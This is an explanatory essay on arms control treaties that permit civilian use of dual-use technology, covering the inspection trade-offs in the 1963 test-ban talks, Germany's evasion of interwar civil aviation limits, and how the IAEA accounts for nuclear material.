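# Arms control agreements that permitted commercial use of the controlled technology

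## The bargain, and the two problems of checking it

In arms control agreements, states agree to limit weapons or the activities that lead to them, and usually to accept some means of checking compliance. Most of the technology involved is dual-use, meaning it serves both military and civilian purposes. A nuclear reactor produces both electricity and plutonium. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A rocket can lift a satellite or a warhead. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of 24 weapons technologies, argues that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian value.

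A state that fears such a weapon could in principle ask for a ban on the whole technology. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give an example from between the two world wars, when the great powers worried about how fast their rivals could build up mechanised armies. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been easy to check, since any new lorry would have been a violation, but they would have had to give up motor transport.

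So governments settle for a bargain in which each party gives up the weapon, keeps the industry, and lets outsiders check that industry. Commercial use here means lawful civilian use of the controlled technology by private firms or by state enterprises such as power utilities. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the 1993 treaty that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, follows this pattern. Article I forbids chemical weapons "under any circumstances". Article VI gives every party the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and requires that the checks avoid hampering economic development. The weakness of the arrangement is that a permitted industry preserves the plants, stocks and trained people that a weapons programme would need.

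### Four ways to draw the line

Negotiators have to separate weapons from commercial goods, and one way is by purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical or a precursor (a chemical from which a chemical weapon can be made) counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but not in an army's gas store. A definition based on purpose also covers newly invented poisons. But inspectors cannot see intentions, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the stated purpose.

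Some agreements draw the line by performance, limiting what a machine can do. The Washington and London naval treaties of the interwar years capped the size and gun calibre of large warships and left merchant shipping alone. Anyone who can measure a ship can apply such a rule, but a navy may lawfully build up to the limit.

A third kind of line is based on quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to destroy or convert the plants that made chemical weapons, but its definition of such a plant excludes any facility able to make less than one tonne of the relevant chemical a year. This threshold spares laboratories a great deal of trouble, but it required the drafters to judge what amount was too small to matter.

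The last method is to list the controlled items. In the 1970s the Zangger Committee, an early supplier group (a set of states that coordinate their export controls on a technology), drew up what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment. When a member exports a listed item to a state without nuclear weapons, the sale triggers IAEA safeguards, the measures by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A customs officer can apply a list without guessing at anyone's motives, as long as somebody keeps it up to date. Treaties often mix the methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention separates permitted from banned activity by purpose, then uses lists, called schedules, to decide which chemicals and factories to inspect.

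### How the checking works

Verification, or checking whether parties keep an agreement, normally starts with a declaration, which is a party's formal report of its relevant sites, materials and activities. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention file their first declarations within 30 days of joining and report on their industry every year after that. This creates work for firms as well as ministries. In Britain, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the responsible office collects information from about 350 organisations each year, and the law requires them to let in OPCW inspectors to verify it.

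A routine inspection is a regular visit to a declared site to check its declaration. Its main purpose is to detect diversion, the moving of material or equipment from declared civilian use to weapons. Under its comprehensive agreements, the IAEA also counts the removal of nuclear material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors who find a shortfall do not also have to find a weapon.

Routine inspections do little to find undeclared factories. Some treaties therefore let a party request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site where it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, given in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, require only twelve hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The host must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. No citizen of the accusing or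 accused state may serve on the team.

Inside the site, inspections follow the rules of managed access, which let the host protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, and require inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random rather than enter them all. It may also limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors can confirm that a vat holds no nerve agent without learning anything about the firm's recipe. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it covered up is unrelated to the suspected violation.

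States also monitor one another without permission and without entering each other's territory, using their own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, after similar talks on freezing long-range missiles had failed in 1964. By the time of the later talks, each side could count the other's missile silos from orbit.

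All of these methods need to detect a violation within the breakout time, the time a party would need to turn permitted civilian capacity into a weapon or another forbidden result. Monthly inspections leave other governments months to react if breakout takes a year, but if it takes two weeks, the party may finish before the next inspection. The IAEA therefore describes its deterrent as the risk of early detection and concedes that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

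### Detection and disclosure

Every agreement that bans a weapon but permits commercial use of its technology faces two problems. One is detection, the difficulty of telling a violation from lawful business. After the First World War, factories that built commercial aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. When the great powers discussed limits on air forces, the United States ruled out direct limits because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended.

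Disclosure is the risk that an inspection gives away military or trade secrets, and it gives honest governments a reason to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found in British cabinet papers that the Admiralty opposed inspections in the early 1930s because some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and Britain was safe only as long as foreigners did not know it. Ministers particularly feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. Britain was hiding weakness, but its evasiveness could easily have looked like concealment of forbidden arms.

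According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that had concealed those programmes. That office also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was backing plots to overthrow his regime. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman rely here on another scholar's reading of captured Iraqi tapes, but the tapes do record officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime.

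How hard each problem is depends on two properties of the technology. Vaynman and Volpe call the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship does not look like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look like civilian ones. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and so how much an inspection may reveal. Long-range rockets have a few narrow uses, while ships have a great many, so an inspector who enters a shipyard to count battleships will see much else.

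Coe and Vaynman's central argument is that the two problems pull against each other: more access makes cheating easier to catch and also exposes more that a rival could use. They set this out as a game between two states, one that may secretly arm and one that watches it. Leaving aside a discount for future gains, the deal deters cheating only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, and so the most a cheat can lose. G is what the cheat gains from a finished weapon, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the penalty, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either through monitoring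 or because the cheat finishes the weapon and reveals it.

A short breakout time requires much closer monitoring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the programme has a one-in-ten chance of success each period, monitoring must detect it at least 22 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in five, the average wait for a weapon falls from ten periods to five, and the minimum detection rate rises to about 63 per cent.

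That sets the minimum monitoring a deal needs. There is also a maximum, because the more an inspector sees, the better the watching state would do if it dropped the deal and attacked or raced to arm. Beyond some level of openness it would prefer to do so, and the other side, knowing this, will not open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only where the minimum is below the maximum. If a state's own spies and satellites already provide the minimum, inspectors are unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman explain the interwar naval treaties this way, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open.

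The ceiling can move when inspections are designed to reveal less. In the 1980s the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at home. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a party has complied, provided both sides trust it. Their model includes only secrets that bear on military power, but a treaty that covers private industry must also protect trade secrets, which give firms their own reasons to resist.

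### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s involved the same trade-off, although a violation could be hidden by earthquakes rather than by an industry. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating an end to all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from a natural tremor. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic memoirs, an American negotiator explained that on-site inspections were meant to follow up suspicious seismograph readings.

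The two sides came to argue over the number of inspections. In August 1960, according to Time magazine's chronology, the Soviet side offered three a year against an American proposal of twenty. In 1961 it withdrew the offer and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies". It later offered two or three again, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, maintained that anything above three amounted to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the diplomatic record. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, put the latest American figure at eight to ten. The American figure was down to seven by February 1963.

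To make the visits less revealing, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security precaution while the Soviet authorities took inspectors to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. But he would not limit inspections to earthquake zones, because tremors are most suspicious where earthquakes are rare. He admitted that such a place might hold a sensitive defence installation, which meant that the most useful inspection could also reveal the most.

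In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner proposed a way round this based on where Soviet earthquakes happened. About three quarters were in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions with few military secrets. He recommended accepting Khrushchev's three inspections a year for the whole country, as a quota of 15 over five years, and adding ten more over the same period for the Kuriles alone. The United States would gain most of the assurance it wanted, and its inspectors would see little of military importance on the extra visits.

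It came too late, and it might never have worked. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 15 July 1963 meeting records that Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections that day. The treaty signed in Moscow three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but underground testing continued. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators removed the need for on-site inspections by leaving out underground tests.

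Fear of spies may not explain the whole dispute. It accounts fairly well for Soviet hostility to inspection in general, but much less well for the refusal to go from three visits to seven, when most of the extra visits might have gone to remote, earthquake-prone areas. Wiesner could not tell whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all, or whether Khrushchev was unable to go above three for internal political reasons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, which seems right. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks whether the adversaries want a deal in the first place, and no inspection scheme can make them want one.

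The agreements in the following sections span a century and industries from airframes to vaccines, but the same questions apply to each. Where did the parties draw the line between military and commercial use? Could inspectors check the commercial side, and if so, how? What protected the secrets of the firms they visited? How did states or companies that still wanted the weapon evade the rules?

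## German civil aircraft after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles came into force in January 1920. Article 198 forbade Germany to have any military or naval air force (English text published by the French Senate), but civil flying remained legal. Vocke (1981), in *Zivilluftfahrt unter dem Versailler Vertrag*, a history of the German aircraft register, points out that the treaty's later articles on air traffic were based on the assumption that Germany would have civil aviation. The treaty banned the manufacture and import of aircraft for only six months.

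The Treaty of Versailles did not define a civil aircraft, and Germany's first airlines flew mostly army surplus. In August 1919 a German company asked to open six airmail routes from Cologne and estimated that it needed 170 aircraft for the Berlin route alone. It had already bought 140 from the German government, and argued that these were exempt from surrender because they were new and had never flown in the war.

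P. R. G. Groves, the British delegation's air adviser, disagreed. In a letter printed in the US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of the Heads of Delegations* (1919), he argued that the answer depended on the type of aircraft. The Gotha was a wartime bomber, and one built without bomb racks was still a bomber because Germany could adapt it for war within 24 hours. Groves doubted that the Allies could stop Germany from building air power under cover of civil aviation, because their leaders had declined the stricter measures their own aviation advisers recommended, and he hoped at most to delay it.

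### Inspectors with the run of the country

The Allied air commission at first claimed every aircraft built to a military order, whoever now owned it. This would have grounded the airlines, so German officials proposed a new register, open only to aircraft that the commission had cleared. In July 1920 the commission allowed 106 former military aircraft and then, after negotiation, 39 more. Owners had to buy them back from the Allies, although they had already paid the German state for them, and many small firms could not afford to.

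The commission kept the number of aircraft low because it feared a hidden military reserve. One airline had aroused suspicion in 1919 by keeping 62 aircraft for a few routes that it flew only occasionally. Vocke writes that the airline needed spares because the old engines kept breaking down. But Vocke also reports that the German army, which no longer had its own aircraft, borrowed the airlines' aircraft for courier and observation flights during the unrest of those years and regularly received lists of where they were. An inspector could not have distinguished spares from a military reserve by counting aircraft.

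The articles reproduced in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* gave the inspectors almost unlimited access on paper. Inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, visit any aircraft factory or airfield, and demand any documents they thought necessary. Germany paid for the commission's 257 staff in Berlin and another 91 in Stuttgart, Munich and Dresden. The articles contained nothing like managed access, so firms had no right to shield their designs.

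Allied inspectors had wide access in Germany because it had lost the war. States do not normally agree to such access. Vaynman and Volpe classify aircraft as very widely used but fairly easy to distinguish by military or civilian use, and find that governments checking limits on them have relied on their own intelligence or on restricted access. The Allies accepted no matching limits on their own aircraft, so German firms and officials risked little except punishment by evading theirs.

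The Germans often evaded the restrictions. *Bauverbot und Begriffsbestimmungen* (Vocke, 1981) reports that approved aircraft stood outside the hangars while newer ones sat in the next building. Firms kept spare engines behind false walls. Mechanics cut the commission's stamps out of crashed aircraft and fitted them into better ones of the same type. One Fokker D VII, a wartime fighter of a type the Allies were searching for, made weather flights from Hamburg for years without registration, because officially it never left the airfield's zone.

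The largest breach was more or less open. In June 1920 the Allies found that Germany still owed them 1,400 aircraft and 5,000 engines, and they extended the six-month ban on manufacture until three months after Germany had delivered them all. The Junkers company kept building its F 13, a small all-metal airliner, arguing that the commission had already cleared the type as civil. By February 1922 the commission had counted 190 aircraft built or begun in breach of the ban, about 100 of them F 13s. The two sides agreed that the Allies would take a quarter of the aircraft and that the rest would be impounded until the ban ended. That entitled the Allies to 25 F 13s, but many of the aircraft had already gone to the United States, Colombia, Danzig and elsewhere.

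### The definitions of 1922

In January 1921 the Allies demanded that Germany accept the longer ban and definitions of civil aircraft that they had not yet written. Germany refused, arguing that the treaty gave no basis for the demand. In May the Allies issued an ultimatum from London, threatening to occupy the whole Ruhr, and the German government accepted. The definitions followed on 14 April 1922, three weeks before the ban ended.

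Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a report of July 1922 in New Zealand's newspaper archive, gives the rules as a French air minister described them. An aircraft counted as military, and Germany could not build it, if it met any one of these conditions:

| Feature | Military if the aircraft could |
|---|---|
| Speed | fly at 170 km/h |
| Ceiling | climb to 4,000 metres |
| Load | carry more than 600 kg |
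| Range | carry more fuel than a set maximum |
| Equipment | readily take military fittings |
| Control | fly without a pilot |

Airship volume limits ranged from 20,000 cubic metres for non-rigid types to 30,000 for rigid ones. Other rules required lists of factories, aircraft and pilots, and limited stocks of engines and parts to what civil aircraft needed. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) also reports limits on weight, dimensions and engine power. Vocke considers engine power the main restriction because speed, climb, ceiling and load all depend on it.

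The Staaken E 4/20 shows how the Allied test for military aircraft worked. Adolf Rohrbach designed it as a four-engine airliner for 12 to 18 passengers, and the Zeppelin works at Staaken finished it in September 1920. It failed the test because its top speed was over 200 km/h. It would also have failed on load, since twelve passengers at 75 kg each weigh 900 kg. An aircraft could count as military without a gun or bomb rack, and the E 4/20 was scrapped in November 1922. The Allies had some reason to worry, because the best fighters of 1920 were hardly faster. The smaller F 13 fared better. After the ban ended, F 13s appeared on the German register in large numbers, most of them bound for foreign buyers.

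A smaller body, the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, replaced the commission and checked designs before construction began. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each planned aircraft, and its members visited the factories. This gave the Allies a good view of German development, and Vocke is surprised by how little they used it. Manufacturers learned to file several versions of a design to keep their options open, so the published lists of approved types include many that nobody built.

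The rules also applied retroactively. In 1922 the Allies ordered the destruction of aircraft they had already cleared, including six that a government office used for survey photography.

The combined effect on manufacturers was severe. During the ban, Junkers kept its skilled workers busy making motorboats, suitcases, cupboards and cutlery from duralumin, its aircraft alloy, while Albatros made furniture. The German government paid firms to open branches abroad so they would not fall behind. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach to Denmark, Heinkel to Sweden and Albatros to Memel. The French minister admitted that this foreign construction, "outside all control", was a delicate point. In another July 1922 report in Papers Past, the director of the German manufacturers' association complained that there was no sharp line between military and civil aircraft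 at that stage, and that the rules would stop experiments in safer flying. The director had an obvious interest in saying so, but Groves, on the Allied side, had made much the same point about the Gotha.

### How the limits aged

The Allies had agreed to review and update the definitions every two years. The first review was due in May 1924, but they did not hold it, despite a German reminder. They reviewed the rules in June 1925 and left them almost unchanged.

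By then German airlines wanted larger and faster aircraft, and Vocke (1981), in *Entwicklung der Zivilluftfahrt ab 1922*, describes how they got them. Junkers had developed a three-engined airliner, the G 24, but it could fly economically only with three of Junkers's own L 2 engines, and that version exceeded the limits. Junkers therefore obtained approval for a range of weaker aircraft under the name "G 23", then flew the powerful ones in Germany, also as "G 23s", with Swiss or Swedish registrations. Junkers's own branch in Malmö was the registered owner of the Swedish ones. Dornier's Wal flying boats, built in Italy, served the Danzig to Stockholm route under Italian registration.

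The German government knew about this and worried mainly about appearances. In September 1925 the transport ministry rebuked Junkers's airline because its regional partners had held public ceremonies to name nominally Swedish airliners after German cities and provinces. The aircraft named "Dresden" quietly became "Diana".

A fixed performance limit lasts only while civilian users do not need to exceed it. The interwar limits on naval guns did not face this problem because shipping lines had no use for bigger guns. Airlines, however, want aircraft that fly faster and higher and carry more. If airliners gain 5 per cent in speed each year, a limit set 20 per cent above the speed of the fastest one will start to restrict them in less than four years. The authorities must then raise the limit, hold the industry back or tolerate evasion. The Allies held the German industry back, but evasion occurred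 anyway.

Military technology also advances. Some of the machines that the Allies condemned in 1922 as fit for war dated from the war, and Vocke notes that they had long been obsolete for fighting. A fixed numerical limit can therefore restrict harmless old equipment and obstruct useful new equipment. Limits on AI training set in FLOP (arithmetic operations) have the same problem. Regular revision would help, but it needs the consent of governments that may be content to see a competitor's industry fall behind.

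### The Paris Air Agreement of 1926

In May 1926 Germany and five of the former Allies agreed to drop the limits. Vocke attributes this to the thaw between France and Germany after the Locarno conference of 1925, and to the skill of Ernst Brandenburg, the head of the German transport ministry's aviation department. France probably had a practical motive too. The treaty had given Allied aircraft the right to fly over Germany and land there, but only until the start of 1923. While the dispute over the civil and military rules continued, a Reuters telegram in the New Zealand Times' *Air Services in Europe* (1926) reported an agreement on air lines that would let French aircraft cross German territory. By then the limits no longer kept large German airliners from flying, only from being registered in Germany.

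The text, which is in the United Nations treaty collection, replaced the numerical limits with other restrictions. Germany could not build or keep aircraft with armour, or with fittings for guns, bombs, torpedoes or their sights. Pilotless aircraft remained illegal. An aeroplane with the characteristics of a "modern" fighter needed a special licence, which the German government could issue only for international races and official records, and Germany could have no more such aircraft than another European country used for the same purposes. Because the agreement specified no speed or ceiling, the standard would change as fighters improved. The agreement made the German transport ministry responsible for judging which aircraft met it.

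Other clauses restricted flying and pilot training. Authorities could not subsidise sport flying or the training of amateur pilots, and competition prizes could not be so large or frequent that they amounted to subsidies. Soldiers and sailors could not fly, apart from 36 who already held licences and up to 36 more, at most six a year, who could learn privately, at their own expense and without special leave. Fifty police officers could train as pilots to supervise commercial aviation, but the police could not own aircraft. Germany also had to act if gliding clubs began to turn out military pilots.

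Verification changed just as much when the Committee of Guarantee withdrew and Germany agreed to keep lists of its factories, aircraft, engines, pilots and airlines available to the League of Nations. In effect, Germany now kept the records that were supposed to reveal its own violations. The League could investigate, but it had no resident inspectors in the factories.

### From airline to air force

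Brandenburg had the confidence of the German army, which according to Vocke supported civil aviation in many ways until 1932. The national airline Luft Hansa (later Lufthansa), founded in 1926, gave Germany crews experienced in long-distance, night and instrument flying, and commercial flying schools trained both airline pilots and future military pilots. Erhard Milch, one of the airline's directors, later ran much of the new air ministry under Hermann Göring. The Junkers Ju 52, Lufthansa's standard airliner in the 1930s, also served the young air force as a stopgap bomber until purpose-built types arrived. The 1926 agreement did not prohibit such an aircraft as long as it carried no military fittings.

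Airline work could not teach air combat, so the army ran a secret school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 to 1933. German airmen flew Fokker fighters bought in the Netherlands there and tested new military aircraft. The Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany but not outside it, so they could not have inspected Lipetsk even if they had stayed in Germany.

Historians generally credit civil aviation with providing the factories, airfields and competent pilots, and the army's secret work with providing the tactics, combat instructors and planning staff. Registration figures suggest that neither had produced a large air fleet before Hitler took power. Germany registered between about 175 and 265 new aircraft a year from 1926 to 1932. It registered about 510 in 1933 and another 583 in the first three months of 1934, which Vocke attributes to pilot training and the build-up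 of the still-disguised air force. The rapid growth came under the new government, which could build on the permitted industry.

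## Nuclear power and the accounting of nuclear material

The Allies limited the performance of German airliners to try to keep them from becoming bombers. Negotiators could not easily limit nuclear power in the same way, because the same plants can supply both industry and weapons. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs usually around 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce either. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new reactor fuel or into bombs.

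### Ownership or inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity producer, and another consultant, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented their plan that March and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

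*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that its consultants first looked for an inspection system that would provide security, but gave up because the facts ruled out inspection as the main safeguard if nations kept the nuclear industry in their own hands. It argues that governments that owned nuclear plants would compete with one another, and that inspection alone could not police this competition.

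The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed putting an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, in charge of the dangerous stages of nuclear work. The Authority would control the uranium mines and run the plants that made fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Nations and private firms would keep the safer work, such as research, medical isotopes, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with other isotopes to make it useless in a bomb. Dilution works for uranium but is much less effective for plutonium, as American weapons scientists later confirmed.

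International ownership would have made violations easier to recognise. Because only the Authority could have lawfully mined uranium, any national mine would have broken the agreement, and inspectors would not have had to determine what the owner meant to do with the ore. The plan would also have let the public use the technology, unlike a ban on making lorries.

The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union blocked it. The plan would have brought foreign managers onto Soviet territory and left the United States with the only atomic bombs until the system was working. Soviet scientists were already building their own bomb.

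The Soviet Union and Britain both had nuclear weapons by December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed a more modest scheme, Atoms for Peace, to the United Nations. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* describes its central idea as a kind of bank from which states could borrow fissile material for peaceful purposes. Few states wanted to take part. The IAEA opened in 1957 with the power to supply material, but the United States and other exporters preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly to their customers. The IAEA mostly inspected plants that governments and utilities owned, an arrangement the 1946 consultants had rejected. Since 2019 it has kept a small fuel bank in Kazakhstan for states whose normal supply fails, with about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one large reactor.

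Early inspections covered only particular sites or shipments, usually because the supplier had required inspection as a condition of sale. A government could therefore accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another one without them. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this limited kind.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, closed that gap for the states that joined it without nuclear weapons. They agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices (Article II) and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five states that had tested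 a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article V offered the other parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers took seriously at the time.

The treaty separates lawful from unlawful activity by purpose, and it permits activities that come very close to making a weapon. A party may enrich uranium to any level, separate plutonium and stockpile both, as long as it declares them and accepts inspection. It may even run a submarine on highly enriched uranium, because a naval reactor is not an explosive device. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state take material out of inspection for such a use after making arrangements with the IAEA. Nobody has yet tested this provision in practice, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026)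 notes that the IAEA is still consulting states that plan to build naval reactors.

Governments disagree about the scope of Article IV. Many developing countries read it as a right to every stage of the fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, noting that it forbids discrimination. The United States and other suppliers answer that the right holds only for states that comply with Article II, and that it does not oblige anyone to sell a particular technology. The text supports both sides to some extent, since it protects "research, production and use" without mentioning enrichment or reprocessing. The dispute matters because a state with a commercial enrichment plant has a much shorter breakout time than one that buys its fuel abroad. Article X also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

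A strict limit on enrichment and reprocessing would have lengthened breakout times, but it would probably have kept some of the most important states out of the treaty. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build weapons, and both wanted a full fuel cycle. The drafters accepted the risk of shorter breakout times and relied on inspectors to notice if a state diverted material to weapons.

### How the accounts work

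Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, so the IAEA's method resembles a financial audit. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against the material physically present. According to an IAEA paper, the treaty brought a move from rules for specific facilities to a system covering the full fuel cycle, which inspectors check at certain strategic points.

A party to the treaty begins by setting up a national accounting office, sending the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, and supplying design information for every plant that will handle it. Inspectors visit to confirm that each building matches the drawings. The IAEA and the state then use the drawings to divide each plant into material balance areas, zones with a boundary where the operator can measure everything that goes in or out. A power station is usually a single area, while a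 fuel factory may have several, perhaps one each for incoming uranium, the process line and finished fuel.

The operator measures and records each transfer across a boundary, and the national office reports the changes to Vienna, normally every month. About once a year the operator stops to take stock of everything inside the area. Inspectors attend, compare the operator's books with the reports in Vienna, and take their own measurements. Portable instruments can identify uranium or plutonium inside a container by the radiation that passes through its wall, and inspectors send small samples to laboratories for more exact analysis. For spent fuel in cooling ponds, they can use a device that detects the faint glow the fuel produces in water.

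Inspectors do not need to measure every item. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a cheat would have to empty four of them to get enough for a bomb. If inspectors choose containers at random, they need to check about 88 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. If the cheat took a little from many containers instead, inspectors would need more accurate measurements to detect the loss, so they usually combine a quick test of many items with a precise test of a few.

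Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring all the material again at every visit. A seal on a container that inspectors have already measured shows whether anyone has opened it since, and cameras record movements around ponds and stores. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again. The IAEA (2026) reported that it had lost this continuity at several plants in Iran after almost a year without access.

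Accounting for nuclear material works well at a power reactor because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. A spent assembly from a common type of reactor contains roughly 5 kg of plutonium, but it weighs more than half a tonne and is lethally radioactive, so nobody can remove one discreetly. A missing assembly also leaves an empty space in the storage pond.

Each year the IAEA uses inspections, satellite images and other information to draw conclusions about states' nuclear material. For 2024 it did so for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It draws this "broader conclusion" only for states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. For another 92 states with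 comprehensive agreements, it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful activities. In the five nuclear-weapon states it inspected a selection of facilities and concluded that the material there had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had lawfully withdrawn it from safeguards.

The remaining 15 states have little or no nuclear material and had signed the original small quantities protocol, an old simplified agreement that suspends both the state's duty to make an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. The IAEA now draws no conclusions about these states, which seems right, since it has no way of knowing. A state can also lose the broader conclusion without being suspected of cheating. According to the European Union, Ukraine lost it for 2025 because the war prevented inspectors from checking some of its declared material.

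### How much, and how soon

The IAEA has to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters and how quickly it must detect one. It judges the size of a loss against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It bases its "timeliness goals" for detection on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

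| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

Critics consider these quantities too large. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. The timeliness goals are open to a similar objection. The IAEA (2026) still uses one month for highly enriched uranium, but its own planning figures suggest that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. The goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a government that diverted material would have to expect exposure within weeks, but they offer little protection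 against one that no longer minds being exposed.

### When the books do not balance

At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as a powder, gas or liquid, inspectors cannot simply count. They rely on a figure called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a small plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg, it should have 60 kg left. If the final stocktaking finds 57 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. The difference is far more likely to come from plutonium stuck to the pipes or lost in the waste, or from slightly inaccurate scales, than from theft. MUF is almost never exactly zero, and it is negative when the plant appears to have gained material.

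The problem grows with the size of the plant. If a commercial reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard the IAEA has used for such plants, the standard error of the annual MUF is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the MUF will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year in three.

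An alarm that went off whenever 8 kg seemed to be missing would give inspectors almost no information, because it would go off in 46 years out of 100 at a plant where nothing had been taken and in 50 years out of 100 at a plant from which someone had taken 8 kg.

To limit false alarms to one honest year in twenty, they have to set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A thief who took exactly that amount would still have an even chance of escaping notice. For the accounts to reveal a theft 95 per cent of the time, the loss must reach 3.29 standard errors:

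3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Detecting the loss of one with the same confidence would require reducing the standard error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of a year's output, which no plant of this size achieves.

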